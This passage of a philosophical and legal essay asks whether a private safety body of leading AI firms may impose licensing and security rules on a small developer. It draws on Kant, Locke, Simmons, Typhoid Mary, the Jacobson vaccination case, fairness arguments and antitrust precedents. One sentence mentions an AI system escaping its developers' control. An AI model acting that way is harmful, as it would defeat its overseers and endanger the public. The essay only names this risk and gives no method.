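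Now suppose that both accept who owns what. Otto has guard dogs and Hannah has none, so he can take her hay whenever he likes. If she respects his barn with no assurance that he will respect hers, she lets his purposes govern her property as well as his own. Kant concludes that she has no enforceable duty to leave Otto's things alone until somebody can guarantee that he will leave hers alone. Even if Otto is generous and never takes any hay, Hannah has hers because of his generosity, and he could change his mind. Hobbes worried that the person who keeps a bargain first might look a fool, whereas Ripstein takes Kant's point to be one of right, that no private person may force another to serve his purposes without a guarantee in return.

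Two people who are honest and trust each other can also disagree about their rights. Suppose a flood moves the stream, and Hannah and Otto each sincerely believe that the new strip of land is theirs. Someone has to judge how the general rules about boundaries apply to that strip, and whichever neighbour gives way lets the other's opinion decide their rights. The same problem arises even in self-defence, although everyone has a right to defend their own body. Two people may each believe in good faith that the other attacked first, and without a court there is no answer beyond what each of them thinks.

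Computer security raises the same difficulty. Alder might honestly think encryption and good passwords protect its weights well enough, while the members think anyone holding such weights needs guards and a sealed room. Ripstein argues that private law uses objective standards, such as the care an ordinary reasonable person would take, because otherwise your safety would depend on how careful I thought I should be. So neither Alder's best efforts nor the members' opinion of them can settle how much care Alder owes.

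Kant's solution combines a legislature that makes rules in everyone's name, an executive that enforces them so that each person can rely on the others, and courts that decide how the rules apply to particular disputes. Hannah may force Otto to enter such an arrangement because it secures his rights as well as hers.

Ripstein says there is no direct argument from the right to one's own body to a duty to enter civil society. That right exists without any government, and you may repel an attacker before there is a legislature. The problems that make government compulsory come from property, contracts and other acquired rights. Once a state exists to secure those rights, it must also be able to make law about injuries to people's bodies. So Kant's argument can support a law against models that help someone start an epidemic, but the support comes from the need for a public legal order. Fearing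 the epidemic doesn't by itself give people the right to govern the developer.

### What Otto has to accept

Hannah may not make Otto obey her. Ripstein writes that the only thing others can force you to do is enter a rightful condition with them, meaning one in which public law settles each person's rights. Kant similarly defines legal equality as a relation in which nobody can lawfully bind another person without also coming under the law by which the other can bind him. If Hannah had the bigger dogs and used them to impose her own boundary, Otto would be no more secure than before.

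It wouldn't help if Hannah's boundary were sensible, either. Ripstein argues that no private person may force you to take part in an arrangement merely because it benefits you, or because you would agree to it if you thought clearly. His argument is a reply to members who say their rules leave everyone, including Alder, better off.

The state Kant describes may not meet his own demand for equality. Cato Unbound's *Kant's Hobbesian Side* (2016) objects that he places the ruler above the law. Kant writes that ruler and subject are not fellow members of a society, and that only people who stand on the same level come under common laws. This is a serious difficulty for his theory of government, but it does not excuse the safety body, because its members are private companies that stand on the same level as Alder.

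### Whether a licensing body run by leading firms could qualify

Suppose the safety body declares that nobody may train a powerful model without a licence from it. Its members write the conditions and decide whether Alder has met them. If they decide it hasn't, the cloud company, which is also a member, cuts off Alder's compute. Kant called a government despotic when it carries out laws it has itself decreed, because the ruler then treats the public will as his own private will. That description fits this body well, even if every condition in the licence is reasonable.

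In Ripstein's patent example, you can't register an invention with your neighbour and thereby gain a right to stop everyone else from making it, because your neighbour has no more power than you do to change other people's duties. A private association has only the powers that its members transfer to it. The ten firms can promise one another to train nothing without a licence, but none of them has the power to put Alder under the same duty, so they can't transfer that power to their association.

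Offering Alder a seat and a vote would not be enough. Ten members could outvote it on every question, and the public, which bears most of the risk, would have no vote. Kant complained that in a direct democracy those who decide against a dissenter call themselves "all" although they "are not quite all". A parliament can outvote people too, but at least in a decent constitution it represents everyone its laws bind, including Alder's staff, its customers and people who have never used an AI model, and it leaves the execution of its laws to others. According to Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, Kant held that people can have rightful relations only in a civil condition with a defined constitutional form. Good management inside a private body cannot replace such a constitution.

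The safety body would therefore need to get its authority from a statute that the legislature could amend or repeal. The statute would also have to bind the ten firms, so that a member that guarded its weights badly would lose its licence, as Alder would. Officials who do not work for Alder's competitors would have to apply the rules, and Alder would need a right of appeal to an ordinary court. The cloud company could still carry out a lawful order to stop supplying an unlicensed developer, but it could not write the order or decide when to give one. Alder would have to obey the law as these officials applied it, but would have no duty to join the firms' association.

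The leading firms could keep an important role as advisers to a public regulator, though they would no longer be in charge. No principle of justice determines whether a testing period should last six weeks or eight. Ripstein notes a similar gap in property law, where an owner must take control of land but the legal system has to choose what counts as control. Engineers at the large developers may know better than anyone which tests find dangerous behaviour, and they could propose the number. A public authority would have to make the decision, after hearing from small developers who might be able to show that six weeks was enough.

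### Locke and Simmons on people who stay outside

Locke, who wrote a century before Kant, thought that Otto could refuse even a good government. In section 95 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he holds that nobody can lose his natural freedom and come under another's political power without his own consent. Any number of people may unite into a community, because doing so leaves everyone else as free as they were in the state of nature. Those outside have no complaint and no duty to join.

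Simmons, whose account of legitimacy follows Locke's, adds that a state can be legitimate for some of the people it controls and not for others, depending on its dealings with each. The safety body could therefore have complete authority over its ten members and none over Alder. Being popular would not give it authority over Alder either. Simmons rejects theories that derive legitimacy from people's belief in it, because people have often come to feel obliged to rulers who merely had irresistible power over them.

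Locke allows people to form a community only if they leave outsiders as they were. The safety body meets this condition while its members inspect one another and delay their own products. If they agreed to deny Alder compute, members who rely on Locke to defend their right to organise would be breaking his condition.

In the introduction to his collected essays, Simmons starts from the premise that each person has a broad right of independence from other people, groups and states. If that is right, other people's insecurity alone does not cancel a peaceful person's liberty. Otto's refusal to accept a court might make Hannah feel unsafe, and she is entitled to buy dogs, build a stronger barn and defend herself if he attacks. But his refusal does not violate her rights, because she never had a right to his submission.

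Simmons also objects that Kantians cannot explain why a particular state may rule a particular population and territory, according to a review of his later book, *Boundaries of Authority*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If two rival public orders each offered Otto a fair legislature and honest judges, Hannah's need for security would require her and Otto to share one, but it would not determine which. This problem is less pressing for a company that already operates under one country's law than for one with customers in fifty countries.

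### The premise that decides the dispute

Kantians deny that Otto is asking only for peace, because he too has a barn and a field and expects Hannah to keep out of them while he is away. Simmons had argued that such demands are ordinary. People buy a rare stamp that others were saving up for, occupy a public tennis court or register a patent, and each act restricts others who never consented to it. Ripstein replies that buying the stamp creates no new duty, because everyone already had to leave it alone when the previous owner had it. Public courts and patents do create duties, but they depend on public institutions. The first person to fence an unowned meadow claims to create a duty for everyone without any such institution. Otto cannot make that claim against Hannah and also refuse every judge who might limit it.

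The dispute therefore depends on whether people can have full, enforceable rights to things outside their own bodies before any public authority exists. Locke and Simmons think they can. If they are right, Otto's rights are complete without a government, and his only duty to Hannah is to leave her and her property alone, as she must leave him and his. If Kant is right that such rights remain provisional until a public authority confirms them, Otto's independence was never complete, and Hannah takes nothing from him by insisting on a court. Showing that Otto is peaceful or that Hannah is afraid would not settle the dispute. Kant's case would be weakest against a hermit who claimed nothing beyond his own body.

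Alder is not like a hermit. It is a company, which exists because the law allows people to form companies, whereas Simmons's premise is about persons. It also expects courts to enforce its cloud contract and police to pursue anyone who steals its weights. Whatever one thinks about Otto, it is hard to see how Alder could rely on public law in these ways and still claim a natural right to be free of public safety rules. On Kant's premise, a legislature may impose such rules without Alder's consent. Someone who extends Simmons's premise to companies would deny the legislature that general authority, though the legislature could still stop particular acts that anyone would have a right to stop. Neither premise gives the ten firms authority over Alder.

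## The healthy carrier and the man who refused vaccination

In 1907, New York's health department locked up a cook who had broken no law and felt well. Five years earlier, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had prosecuted a pastor for refusing a smallpox vaccination. In both cases a public authority applied the compulsion and courts reviewed it, so the objection that competitors have no right to govern one another doesn't apply. The remaining question is whether people who endanger others through no fault of their own must accept a burden for the others' safety, and how large a burden.

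### Mary Mallon

Mary Mallon was an Irish immigrant who cooked for wealthy families in and around New York. In the late summer of 1906, six of the eleven people in a rented house at Oyster Bay, Long Island, came down with typhoid fever, which killed about one in ten of those who caught it. The owner, worried about finding new tenants, hired George Soper, an expert on epidemics. In *Typhoid Mary*, Soper (1919) describes ruling out the water, the milk and the clams before noticing that the family had changed cooks three weeks before the outbreak. He found that typhoid had broken out in seven of the eight families Mallon had worked for in ten years, and counted 26 cases and one death.

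As far as anyone knew, Mallon had never had typhoid. She was a healthy carrier, someone who harbours the bacteria without symptoms and can pass them on for years. Soper believed that she infected the Oyster Bay household with ice cream containing peaches she had cut by hand. When he asked her for samples of blood, urine and faeces, she chased him out of the house with a carving fork, according to White (2020), in *Favourite DIB lives*. The idea that a healthy person could spread typhoid was still unfamiliar to most American doctors. Mallon also thought she had evidence on her side, because she had nursed the sick during an outbreak in Maine and her grateful employer had paid her extra.

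In March 1907, police and health officials took Mallon to a hospital by force. Most tests over the following months found typhoid bacteria, though for weeks at a time they found none, and the health department moved her to a cottage on North Brother Island in the East River. Doctors wanted to remove her gallbladder, where they thought the bacteria lived. Tyson's *In Her Own Words* prints a letter of June 1909 in which Mallon says that she refused, and that one doctor admitted the operation might not help her. She was probably right to refuse, since the historian Alan Kraut reports that the department removed the gallbladders of five other patients and cured none of them. Mallon also wrote that officials had been about to discharge her in January 1908, until she told them she would go back to New York. A nurse then advised her to say she was going to a sister in Connecticut, though she had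 no sister there. If her account is accurate, some of the staff were willing to let the risk of infection move to another state.

By 1909 she had spent two years on the island without a hearing. Her lawyers argued that she had committed no crime, had never knowingly hurt anyone and was apparently serving a life sentence. *The Budapest Congress* (1909), a column of medical news, reports that Justice Erlanger expressed sympathy for her but said the court must protect the community. He allowed her to apply again after another examination.

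A new health commissioner released her in February 1910. In return, she swore to give up cooking and take hygienic precautions, and she had to report regularly to the department. She went to work in a laundry, which was harder than cooking and paid less, and some time after September 1912 she returned to cooking. Early in 1915, 25 people at the Sloane maternity hospital in Manhattan caught typhoid, most of them nurses and other staff, and two died. Mallon had been working in the kitchen under a false name. The department sent her back to the island, where she stayed until she died in 1938. Soper attributes 51 cases to her and thought the true number was probably larger, while Tyson gives 47, with three deaths.

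New York treated other carriers very differently. By 1938 the city knew of more than 400 of them. Vanderslott, Kumar and colleagues (2023) write in *Typhoid Control in an Era of Antimicrobial Resistance* that most typhoid carriers could stay in their communities if they took precautions such as not preparing food, although authorities detained some by force. One New York carrier, Tony Labella, caused 87 cases and two deaths, then evaded the health department's restrictions and caused 35 more cases and three more deaths. Officials helped him find other work. Time reported that the department had confined another carrier, Frederick Moersch, whom it linked to 58 cases at an ice cream parlour, because he had broken a promise to it. Cutter (2020) overlooks at least this case when stating in *Typhoid Mary/Mary Mallon* that the city quarantined none of the 400. Moersch eventually got out, and White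 regards Mallon as the only carrier whom the city confined permanently.

Mallon's risk was direct, since a guest who ate her ice cream could fall ill without anybody doing wrong. She therefore resembles a developer whose model may have a dangerous fault that even the developer hasn't noticed, more than one whose weights a thief might steal. Alder believes that its untested model is safe, as Mallon believed that she was healthy, but neither belief is true just because it is sincere. A test would settle the matter for both, and the case for compelling Mallon to take one was strong. A stool sample would have embarrassed her somewhat, a negative result might have cleared her, and the department already had a record of seven households, whereas nobody has a comparable record against Alder.

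Confinement was much harder to justify than the test. Soper's figures put 24 of the 26 early cases in the five years before her arrest, or about five a year. At the usual death rate, that comes to one death every two years. That danger seems ample reason to keep someone out of other people's kitchens, but it doesn't justify keeping her on an island if she would be harmless in another job. PBS's *Typhoid Mary* points out that the city never trained her for work comparable to cooking and that she had no welfare system to fall back on. Nozick's principle of compensation would have required the public to make up the difference in her wages, which would probably have been cheaper than keeping her on the island. According to Mallon's letter, the city's health commissioner complained that she was "a very expensive woman".

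Her second confinement is easier to defend. Soper thought she had lost every claim to innocence by 1915, because she had broken her promise and knew what her cooking did. White believes she never accepted the science, but she had still given her word, and she took a job feeding hospital patients under a false name that would prevent anyone from checking on her. Even so, the later treatment of carriers suggests officials did not need to hold her for another 23 years. LSU Law Center's *Carrier State* describes current American practice, which lets carriers live and work among other people but bars them from handling food or looking after children.

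### Henning Jacobson

Smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1902. State law let a local health board require vaccination when it thought public safety called for it, and fined adults who refused $5. The Cambridge board told every resident without a successful vaccination in the previous five years to get one, free of charge. Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor, refused. He said that a vaccination in childhood had made him ill for a long time and that one of his sons had also reacted badly. A court fined him the $5, and he appealed, eventually to the US Supreme Court.

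In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the justices upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the Constitution does not give each person a right to be free of restraint at all times, and that a community may protect itself against an epidemic that threatens its members. Doctors disagreed about vaccination, but he thought the legislature was entitled to choose between their views. He compared Jacobson to a healthy traveller whose ship has had cases of yellow fever or cholera. Officials may keep such a traveller in quarantine until they know the danger has passed, though he has done nothing wrong and may not be infected.

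The ruling had limits. Harlan warned that a health rule might go so far beyond what safety required that courts would have to step in, for instance if it had no real connection with public health. He also said that it would be cruel to vaccinate an adult whose health made it dangerous, and that courts could protect such a person, but Jacobson had not shown that he was one. Nor did the law authorise anyone to vaccinate him by force. In 2020, when the Supreme Court blocked New York's pandemic limits on religious services, Justice Neil Gorsuch stressed that the burden on Jacobson had been modest, since he could take the vaccine, pay the fine or claim an exemption.

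Judges have sometimes ignored those limits. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a young woman whom the state called feeble-minded, and cited *Jacobson* as its only precedent. A principle that had justified a $5 fine during an epidemic thus helped to justify an irreversible operation on someone who endangered nobody. The lesson for AI is that a court that allows a regulator to make Alder test a model has not thereby allowed it to close Alder down.

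The health department acted on detailed evidence about Mallon, while Cambridge had no evidence against Jacobson in particular, and he probably did not have smallpox. Cambridge didn't need such evidence because it asked the same small thing of nearly everybody. This is a useful model for regulating developers with clean records. A legislature could require a cheap test from every company that releases a powerful model without first proving that any of them is dangerous. But it would need strong evidence about Alder itself before imposing something as severe as a shutdown on Alder alone.

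### Innocent threats

Philosophers have argued about people like Mallon mostly through cases of self-defence. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Self-Defense* (1991), asks readers to imagine lying on a deck beneath a cliff. A villain pushes a heavy man off the top. If he lands on you, he will survive and you will die, but you can move an awning so that he misses you and falls to his death. He is an innocent threat, because he endangers your life through no fault or action of his own. Thomson thinks you may move the awning, because he will infringe your right not to be killed if he lands on you, whether or not he can help it. She thinks you may not kill a bystander to save yourself, because the bystander is not about to infringe any right of yours.

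Michael Otsuka disagrees in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994). He argues that a falling stone cannot violate anyone's rights, and that the falling man has no more control over what happens than a stone would. The man's body is heading for you by bad luck, which makes him no more responsible for your danger than a bystander is, so killing him is as wrong as killing a bystander. Otsuka extends the argument to attackers who are not responsible for their actions.

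Both philosophers are writing about killing, and their disagreement matters less when the harm imposed is smaller. Most people who side with Otsuka would still let you break the falling man's wrist to save your life, and many would let you break a bystander's wrist if there were no other way. Blameless people can therefore be made to bear small burdens, such as a stool sample or a $5 fine, because the harm these prevent is so much greater. Years on an island are a much larger burden, and imposing them on a blameless person requires a reason like Thomson's for treating her differently from anybody else.

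Jeff McMahan's *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005) suggests another reason. In his example, a careful driver keeps his car in good order, but it suddenly goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. Although the driver is not to blame, McMahan holds that the pedestrian may defend herself against him, because he chose to do something he knew carried a small risk of killing people, and she didn't. McMahan thinks that when bad luck means someone must be harmed, it should be the person who took the risk.

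That reasoning fits Alder better than it fits Mallon before 1907, because Mallon did not then know that her cooking was dangerous. Alder chose to train a powerful model, knows that such models sometimes cause damage nobody predicted, and hopes to profit from the model. If either Alder must pay for a test or strangers must bear the risk of an untested model, Alder has the weaker claim to be spared. But the members of the safety body have made the same choice, often with more powerful models. McMahan's reasoning supports putting the cost on developers as a class, but it does not entitle the large ones to shift their share onto Alder.

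### Brennan's argument for compulsory vaccination

Jacobson might have said that one more unvaccinated man made no difference in a city the size of Cambridge. Jason Brennan answers that defence in *A Libertarian Case for Mandatory Vaccination* (2018). He argues from libertarianism because it seems the view least likely to support mandatory vaccination. Libertarians generally deny that the state may force people to serve the common good, and Brennan's argument doesn't require them to give up that view. It relies on what he calls the clean hands principle, which forbids people to take part in collectively imposing unjust harm, or an unjust risk of harm, on others.

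Brennan's example is a firing squad that is about to shoot an innocent child. Each bullet is enough to kill, and the squad will fire whether or not you join, so joining would leave the child no worse off. Nearly everyone thinks you must still refuse, and that others may force you to stay out. Brennan argues that people who refuse vaccines are in a similar position. Together they create a serious risk for babies, people with weak immune systems and others whom vaccines cannot protect, and each refuser takes part in imposing that risk even if his own share is too small to measure. He concludes that the state may stop a refuser for the same reason it may stop an assault.

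Brennan's argument requires that the vaccine be safe and effective and the disease serious. Even libertarians let people impose some risk on one another, since otherwise nobody could drive, so the argument also requires that refusers impose more risk than people must ordinarily accept. In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), where he used the same principle against careless voting, Brennan limited it to cases in which avoiding the harmful activity is only a small burden.

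Critics have doubted the comparison with a firing squad, because its members act together and intend to kill, whereas people who skip a vaccination have no common plan and most never infect anybody. Jessica Flanigan's *A Defense of Compulsory Vaccination* (2014) avoids some of this difficulty by comparing vaccine refusal to firing a gun into the air to celebrate a holiday. The bullet will probably land harmlessly, but a city may ban the practice because now and then one kills somebody. This is a good reason even if the celebrators have no common plan, because each creates a risk of his own.

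Suppose that Alder is one of 300 small developers, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of having its weights stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 26 per cent. If all 300 follow the safety body's security rules and each cuts its own risk to 1 in 10,000, that chance drops to about 3 per cent. If only Alder follows them, it drops by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Each of the 300 developers can therefore truthfully say that its own precautions hardly change the overall risk.

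On these assumptions the members don't need Brennan's principle. Alder's own risk is small but adds to everyone else's, so Flanigan's analogy is enough. They do need Brennan's principle if the models are interchangeable. A thief who would settle for any model of this kind will steal from whichever company has poor security. As long as 299 others are careless, better security at Alder might not prevent any thefts. Alder's carelessness would then be like joining the firing squad, and the clean hands principle explains why Alder should secure its weights anyway.

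The size of the burden weakens the argument. A vaccination takes a few minutes, whereas the security rules would take a third of Alder's revenue, which is hard to call a small burden for staying out of a harmful activity. The members might say that Alder has a less expensive way to stay out, which is not to hold such weights at all, and that the burden should be measured by that option. That would be a reasonable answer if the models could kill large numbers of people. Otherwise, it would mean closing a business over a risk that society might accept from a chemical plant.

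Brennan's principle also doesn't easily cover competitive pressure, because the rival that skips its tests makes that choice itself. If tempting the rival counted as taking part in a collective imposition of risk, so would a shop's low prices when they tempt a competitor to ignore fire regulations. But if Alder also cuts its own testing because its rivals have cut theirs, it is one of the companies imposing the risk, and it can't excuse itself by saying that the race would have gone on without it.

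The clean hands principle in Brennan's argument also gives no reason to compel someone who is already immune to be vaccinated, because a person who has had measles adds nothing to the danger by refusing. A developer that guards and tests its models as well as any member does is in the same position, even if it pays no dues and never attends a meeting.

### The fairness argument

The immune man may still owe something for a different reason. Vaccination can give a town herd immunity, where a disease can't spread because too few people are left who could catch it. Everyone who was vaccinated accepted a sore arm and a small risk of something worse. A person who refuses, and stays healthy because his neighbours didn't, benefits without sharing that burden. Harlan touched on this when he objected that Jacobson wanted to defy the authorities while enjoying the general protection of local government.

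H. L. A. Hart gave the idea its modern form in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). When people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their freedom, those who have obeyed the rules have a right to similar obedience from those who have benefited. The beneficiaries owe this duty to the people who cooperated, even if they never promised to obey. John Rawls, in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964), added conditions. The scheme must be just, its benefits must depend on nearly everyone cooperating, cooperation must involve some sacrifice, and people must be able to enjoy the benefits without doing their share. A person who accepts the benefits of such a scheme has to do his part. Alder's free ride on public trust seems to fit this description.

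Nozick's best-known objection is the story of a neighbourhood with a public-address system. Your 364 neighbours take turns running it, one day each, playing records and telling funny stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed it. Nozick thinks you obviously don't have to give up a day when your turn comes. You might have preferred a free day and no broadcasts, and nobody asked you. He argues more generally that people can't give you something you did not request and then demand something in return, however kindly they meant it. If they could, any group might create obligations for its neighbours by starting a scheme. He adds that even if a duty of fairness did exist, it would not follow that others may enforce it.

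The story works partly because the broadcasts reach you whether you like it or not. A. John Simmons centres his account in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) on this point, distinguishing between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. Suppose a neighbourhood decides to dig a well and one resident, Jones, says he wants no part of it. Once his neighbours have dug the well, he creeps out at night and takes water. Jones has accepted a benefit, and his neighbours can fairly demand that he share the cost. If the well had merely raised the water level under his garden, he would have received a benefit without accepting it.

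This test is difficult to apply to benefits that nobody can decline without moving away, such as an army's protection or cleaner air. Simmons allows that a person can accept even these, but only if he knows that they come from other people's cooperation and thinks them worth what he is expected to contribute. Simmons doubts that most citizens think about their governments this way, and concludes that few of them have a duty of fairness to obey.

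Alder merely receives a benefit if it sells its products in a market where people trust AI a little more than before. It actively takes one if its salespeople tell customers that the industry now works to a strict common standard, or if its engineers use the test methods that the members developed at their own expense. The members may then reasonably charge Alder for the tests or the use of the name, but this wouldn't entitle them to decide when Alder may release a model.

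### Klosko and indispensable goods

George Klosko thinks Nozick made his case too easy by using entertainment as his example. In *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), he argues that people can be obliged to help provide some benefits they have not accepted. He sets three conditions: the good must be worth the burden of contributing, the scheme must share benefits and burdens fairly, and the good must be "presumptively beneficial", meaning that anyone needs it for an acceptable life, whatever else they want. His examples include national defence, law and order, and protection from epidemics. If your neighbours are defending the town against an army, it would be odd to say that you owe them nothing because you never asked to be defended.

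Klosko also extends the duty to goods that people could manage without, such as roads, if they help to supply indispensable ones, but a scheme that offered only conveniences would create no duty. Herd immunity against smallpox is indispensable on his account, while Nozick's broadcasts plainly aren't.

After Klosko published an early version of the argument, Simmons replied in *The Anarchist Position* (1987) that needing a good does not make a person a participant in the scheme that supplies it. Someone might want protection but think that this scheme provides it badly, at too high a price, or by immoral means, and might have preferred to arrange his own. Klosko's condition about cost partly answers this, because it means that nobody owes anything for a good that isn't worth its price to him. But somebody has to judge whether it is, and the people collecting the money should not be the ones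 to do so. The objection is also weaker when people cannot get the good separately, as with herd immunity, which a man cannot buy for himself the way he can hire a guard.

AI safety could mean several things, and only some of them would meet Klosko's test. Public trust in AI products would fail it, as the broadcasts do, because people can live acceptable lives without it, even if companies profit from it and customers may find it pleasant. Protection from a pandemic designed with a stolen model's help would qualify, as would protection from a system that escapes its developers' control and does great damage. Nobody can buy such protection separately. Alder's employees receive it along with everyone else and need it just as much.

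The scheme would also have to supply the good, and whether it does is an empirical question. By 1905, smallpox vaccination had a century of experience behind it. If nobody can show that an eight-week testing period catches dangerous models that a four-week period would miss, the extra four weeks are a burden without a known benefit, and Alder owes no equivalent sacrifice. This is true even if the members honestly believe in their rule.

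AI raises a further difficulty because the members of the safety body build the models that make it dangerous, whereas Jacobson's neighbours had not created smallpox. When the members test a model before release, they are largely refraining from exposing other people to a risk, which they ought to do anyway. A man who digs a pit beside a public path must fence it at his own expense, and he can't charge walkers for the protection. So the public owes the members nothing for their restraint. Alder can't quite claim that it owes them nothing, because it is digging a pit as well. If ten diggers have paid for fences and the eleventh has not, the ten have a complaint about the eleventh even though none of them deserves thanks. Likewise, the members may be losing business to a company that has saved money by endangering the public.

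Alder answers their complaint once it fences its own pit. Beyond that, fairness might require it to contribute to things that no developer can supply alone, such as research into better tests or a system for warning others about a new kind of attack. Countries that stay outside a treaty face the same temptation to let others pay. Alder's contribution would be modest if it were based on revenue. If companies with combined revenue of $200 billion shared a programme costing $20 million a year, Alder would pay $1,200. Splitting the cost equally among the eleven companies would instead charge Alder about $1.8 million, more than a seventh of its revenue. Klosko's condition that burdens be shared fairly would rule out this flat fee, and Alder declined to join partly because of the fees.

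## Private safety bodies that control a supply: gas heaters and nuclear plants

Public officials confined Mary Mallon and fined Henning Jacobson, but the safety bodies in this section are private. In the 1950s, a small gas heater manufacturer in Lombard, Illinois, was in a dispute with a private association whose members included its competitors and the companies that sold gas to its customers. The association was taken to court as an alleged conspiracy. A generation later, American electricity companies founded a private institute to inspect one another's nuclear plants, with help from a body that controls insurance the plants need. A presidential commission recommended that institute as a model for the oil industry. Alder's safety body, which has a cloud company among its members, resembles both the association and the institute.

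### A heater that customers could not run

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association tested such burners in its own laboratories and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its burner twice but did not get the seal. It then sued the association and ten of its members under the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute that bans agreements in restraint of trade. Two of the ten were gas utilities, two ran pipelines, and six made gas burners.

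The company claimed that the association had no objective standards and that competing manufacturers influenced the tests. It said its burner was safer and more efficient than burners with the seal, and just as durable. The utilities refused to supply gas for any burner without the seal, so nobody had a reason to buy one. The amended complaint in Radiant Burners (1958) alleged that practically all the public utility companies belonged to the association, in which case customers could hardly look for another supplier.

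Two lower courts dismissed the suit without a trial. The court of appeals saw no harm to the public because the complaint did not show that fewer gas burners were being sold or that buyers had been deprived of a better one. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. The justices held that a joint refusal to supply gas belonged to a class of restraints that the Sherman Act forbids by their nature, so Radiant did not have to prove wider harm. They added that the law forbids such a refusal even when the victim is a single manufacturer too small to matter to the economy, a point that Alder, with its forty employees, could also make.

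The justices did not find that any of the allegations were true. At that stage of a lawsuit, judges decide only whether the alleged facts would break the law if proved. The Supreme Court's decision therefore leaves open whether the burner was dangerous and whether the testers were biased. It is also unclear whether an honest test would have protected the utilities from liability, since the justices objected to the joint refusal whatever the burner's merits. The year after that decision, the suit was back in the district court, where, in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. American Gas Association* (1962), the parties were arguing about whether a corporation may keep its communications with its lawyers secret.

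A faulty gas heater can fill a bedroom with carbon monoxide without anyone else doing wrong. If the association was right about the burner, the company was imposing a direct risk, as Mallon did, and somebody should have stopped the sales. But the people who judged the burner allegedly included manufacturers who would gain customers if it failed. The company was also willing to be tested. It asked for the test twice and complained that it could not get a fair one, whereas Alder has not yet let any outsider examine its model.

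A single utility that tested the burner itself and found that it leaked would have been in a much stronger position. Radiant Burners sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements, not decisions a company makes alone. The utility's customers would still have had no other gas supply, but other utilities could have reached a different conclusion, and their experience with the burner might have shown who was right.

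### A private group with its own courts

Twenty years before the heater case, the Supreme Court considered an open boycott by the Fashion Originators' Guild, a private group of 176 dress manufacturers who objected to other firms copying their designs and selling the copies for less. The designs had no patent or copyright, so the copying broke no federal law. The Guild called it "style piracy" and refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies.

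The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copied dresses. It ran a trial tribunal and an appeal tribunal to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its members' books and fined those who broke the rules. It sent manufacturers red cards naming the shops that did not cooperate. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them because they feared losing their supplies. Members made over 60 per cent of the women's garments that sold wholesale for $10.75 or more, and most shops had to stock some of them.

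In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order that the Guild stop its practices. The Court called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" that made rules for commerce and punished violations in its own tribunals, and said it was trespassing on the power of Congress. The Guild had offered evidence that its methods were reasonable and protected manufacturers, workers, shops and customers, but the Court held that the FTC was entitled to refuse to hear much of it. The Court also said that even if copying had been a legal wrong in every state, the manufacturers would not have been entitled to band together to suppress it.

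Simmons's distinction between justification and legitimacy helps explain the ruling. A ban on copying might have been a good rule, and Congress could have passed one, but the manufacturers had no right to impose it on shops. Having an appeal tribunal didn't give them that right, because the tribunal belonged to the Guild.

Stopping a pandemic is a morally better reason for a boycott than protecting dress designs, but American courts have been reluctant to let private groups use safety to justify restraining competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the argument rested on the assumption that competition itself was unreasonable, and Congress had decided otherwise. AI companies that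 want to agree among themselves to slow down face the same problem.

### When exclusion and private standards are lawful

Private bodies often exclude people lawfully. In 1978 a cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without giving a reason or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same price, but it lost its yearly rebate of about $10,000.

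The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) that this expulsion was not automatically unlawful unless the cooperative had market power or sole access to something that rivals needed to compete. Without proof of either, a court must weigh the actual effects on competition. The justices treated the heater case as an example of the more serious kind, because the association had denied a manufacturer a certificate it needed. On this reasoning, Alder has a weak complaint if the safety body only denies it a members' discount on testing software, but a strong one if membership is the only way to get compute.

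The missing hearing did not affect the result. The justices said that antitrust law doesn't itself require joint ventures to follow any procedure, and that no procedure would save an unlawful boycott. A hearing did matter in an earlier case, *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas dealers who were not members, and it ignored the dealers' request for a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the exchange. Congress had authorised it to regulate itself, but the justices held that it could use this power against outsiders only if it gave them a fair hearing. If the safety body has no such power from a statute, giving Alder a hearing would be decent, but it would not make a joint refusal of compute lawful.

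Writing a standard raises different problems from enforcing one, as a dispute over plastic tubing showed. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law with few changes. In 1980 the code allowed steel tubing for wires inside buildings, and a manufacturer of plastic tubing asked the association to allow plastic as well. One of the association's expert panels agreed, so the proposal went to a vote at the annual meeting.

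The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. The largest steel producer alone brought 155, including a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury found that the steel producer had not broken the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, because burning plastic might release poisonous fumes in a tall building. The jury still found the producer liable for subverting the process and awarded $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law requires to be tripled.

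In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as protected political lobbying. The justices said that antitrust law permits competitors to write standards together only on the understanding that they will do so impartially and for the benefit of competition. The process must therefore have safeguards against control by members who would gain from a restriction. The justices also noted that courts examine joint efforts to enforce a private standard more closely than agreements on what the standard should be.

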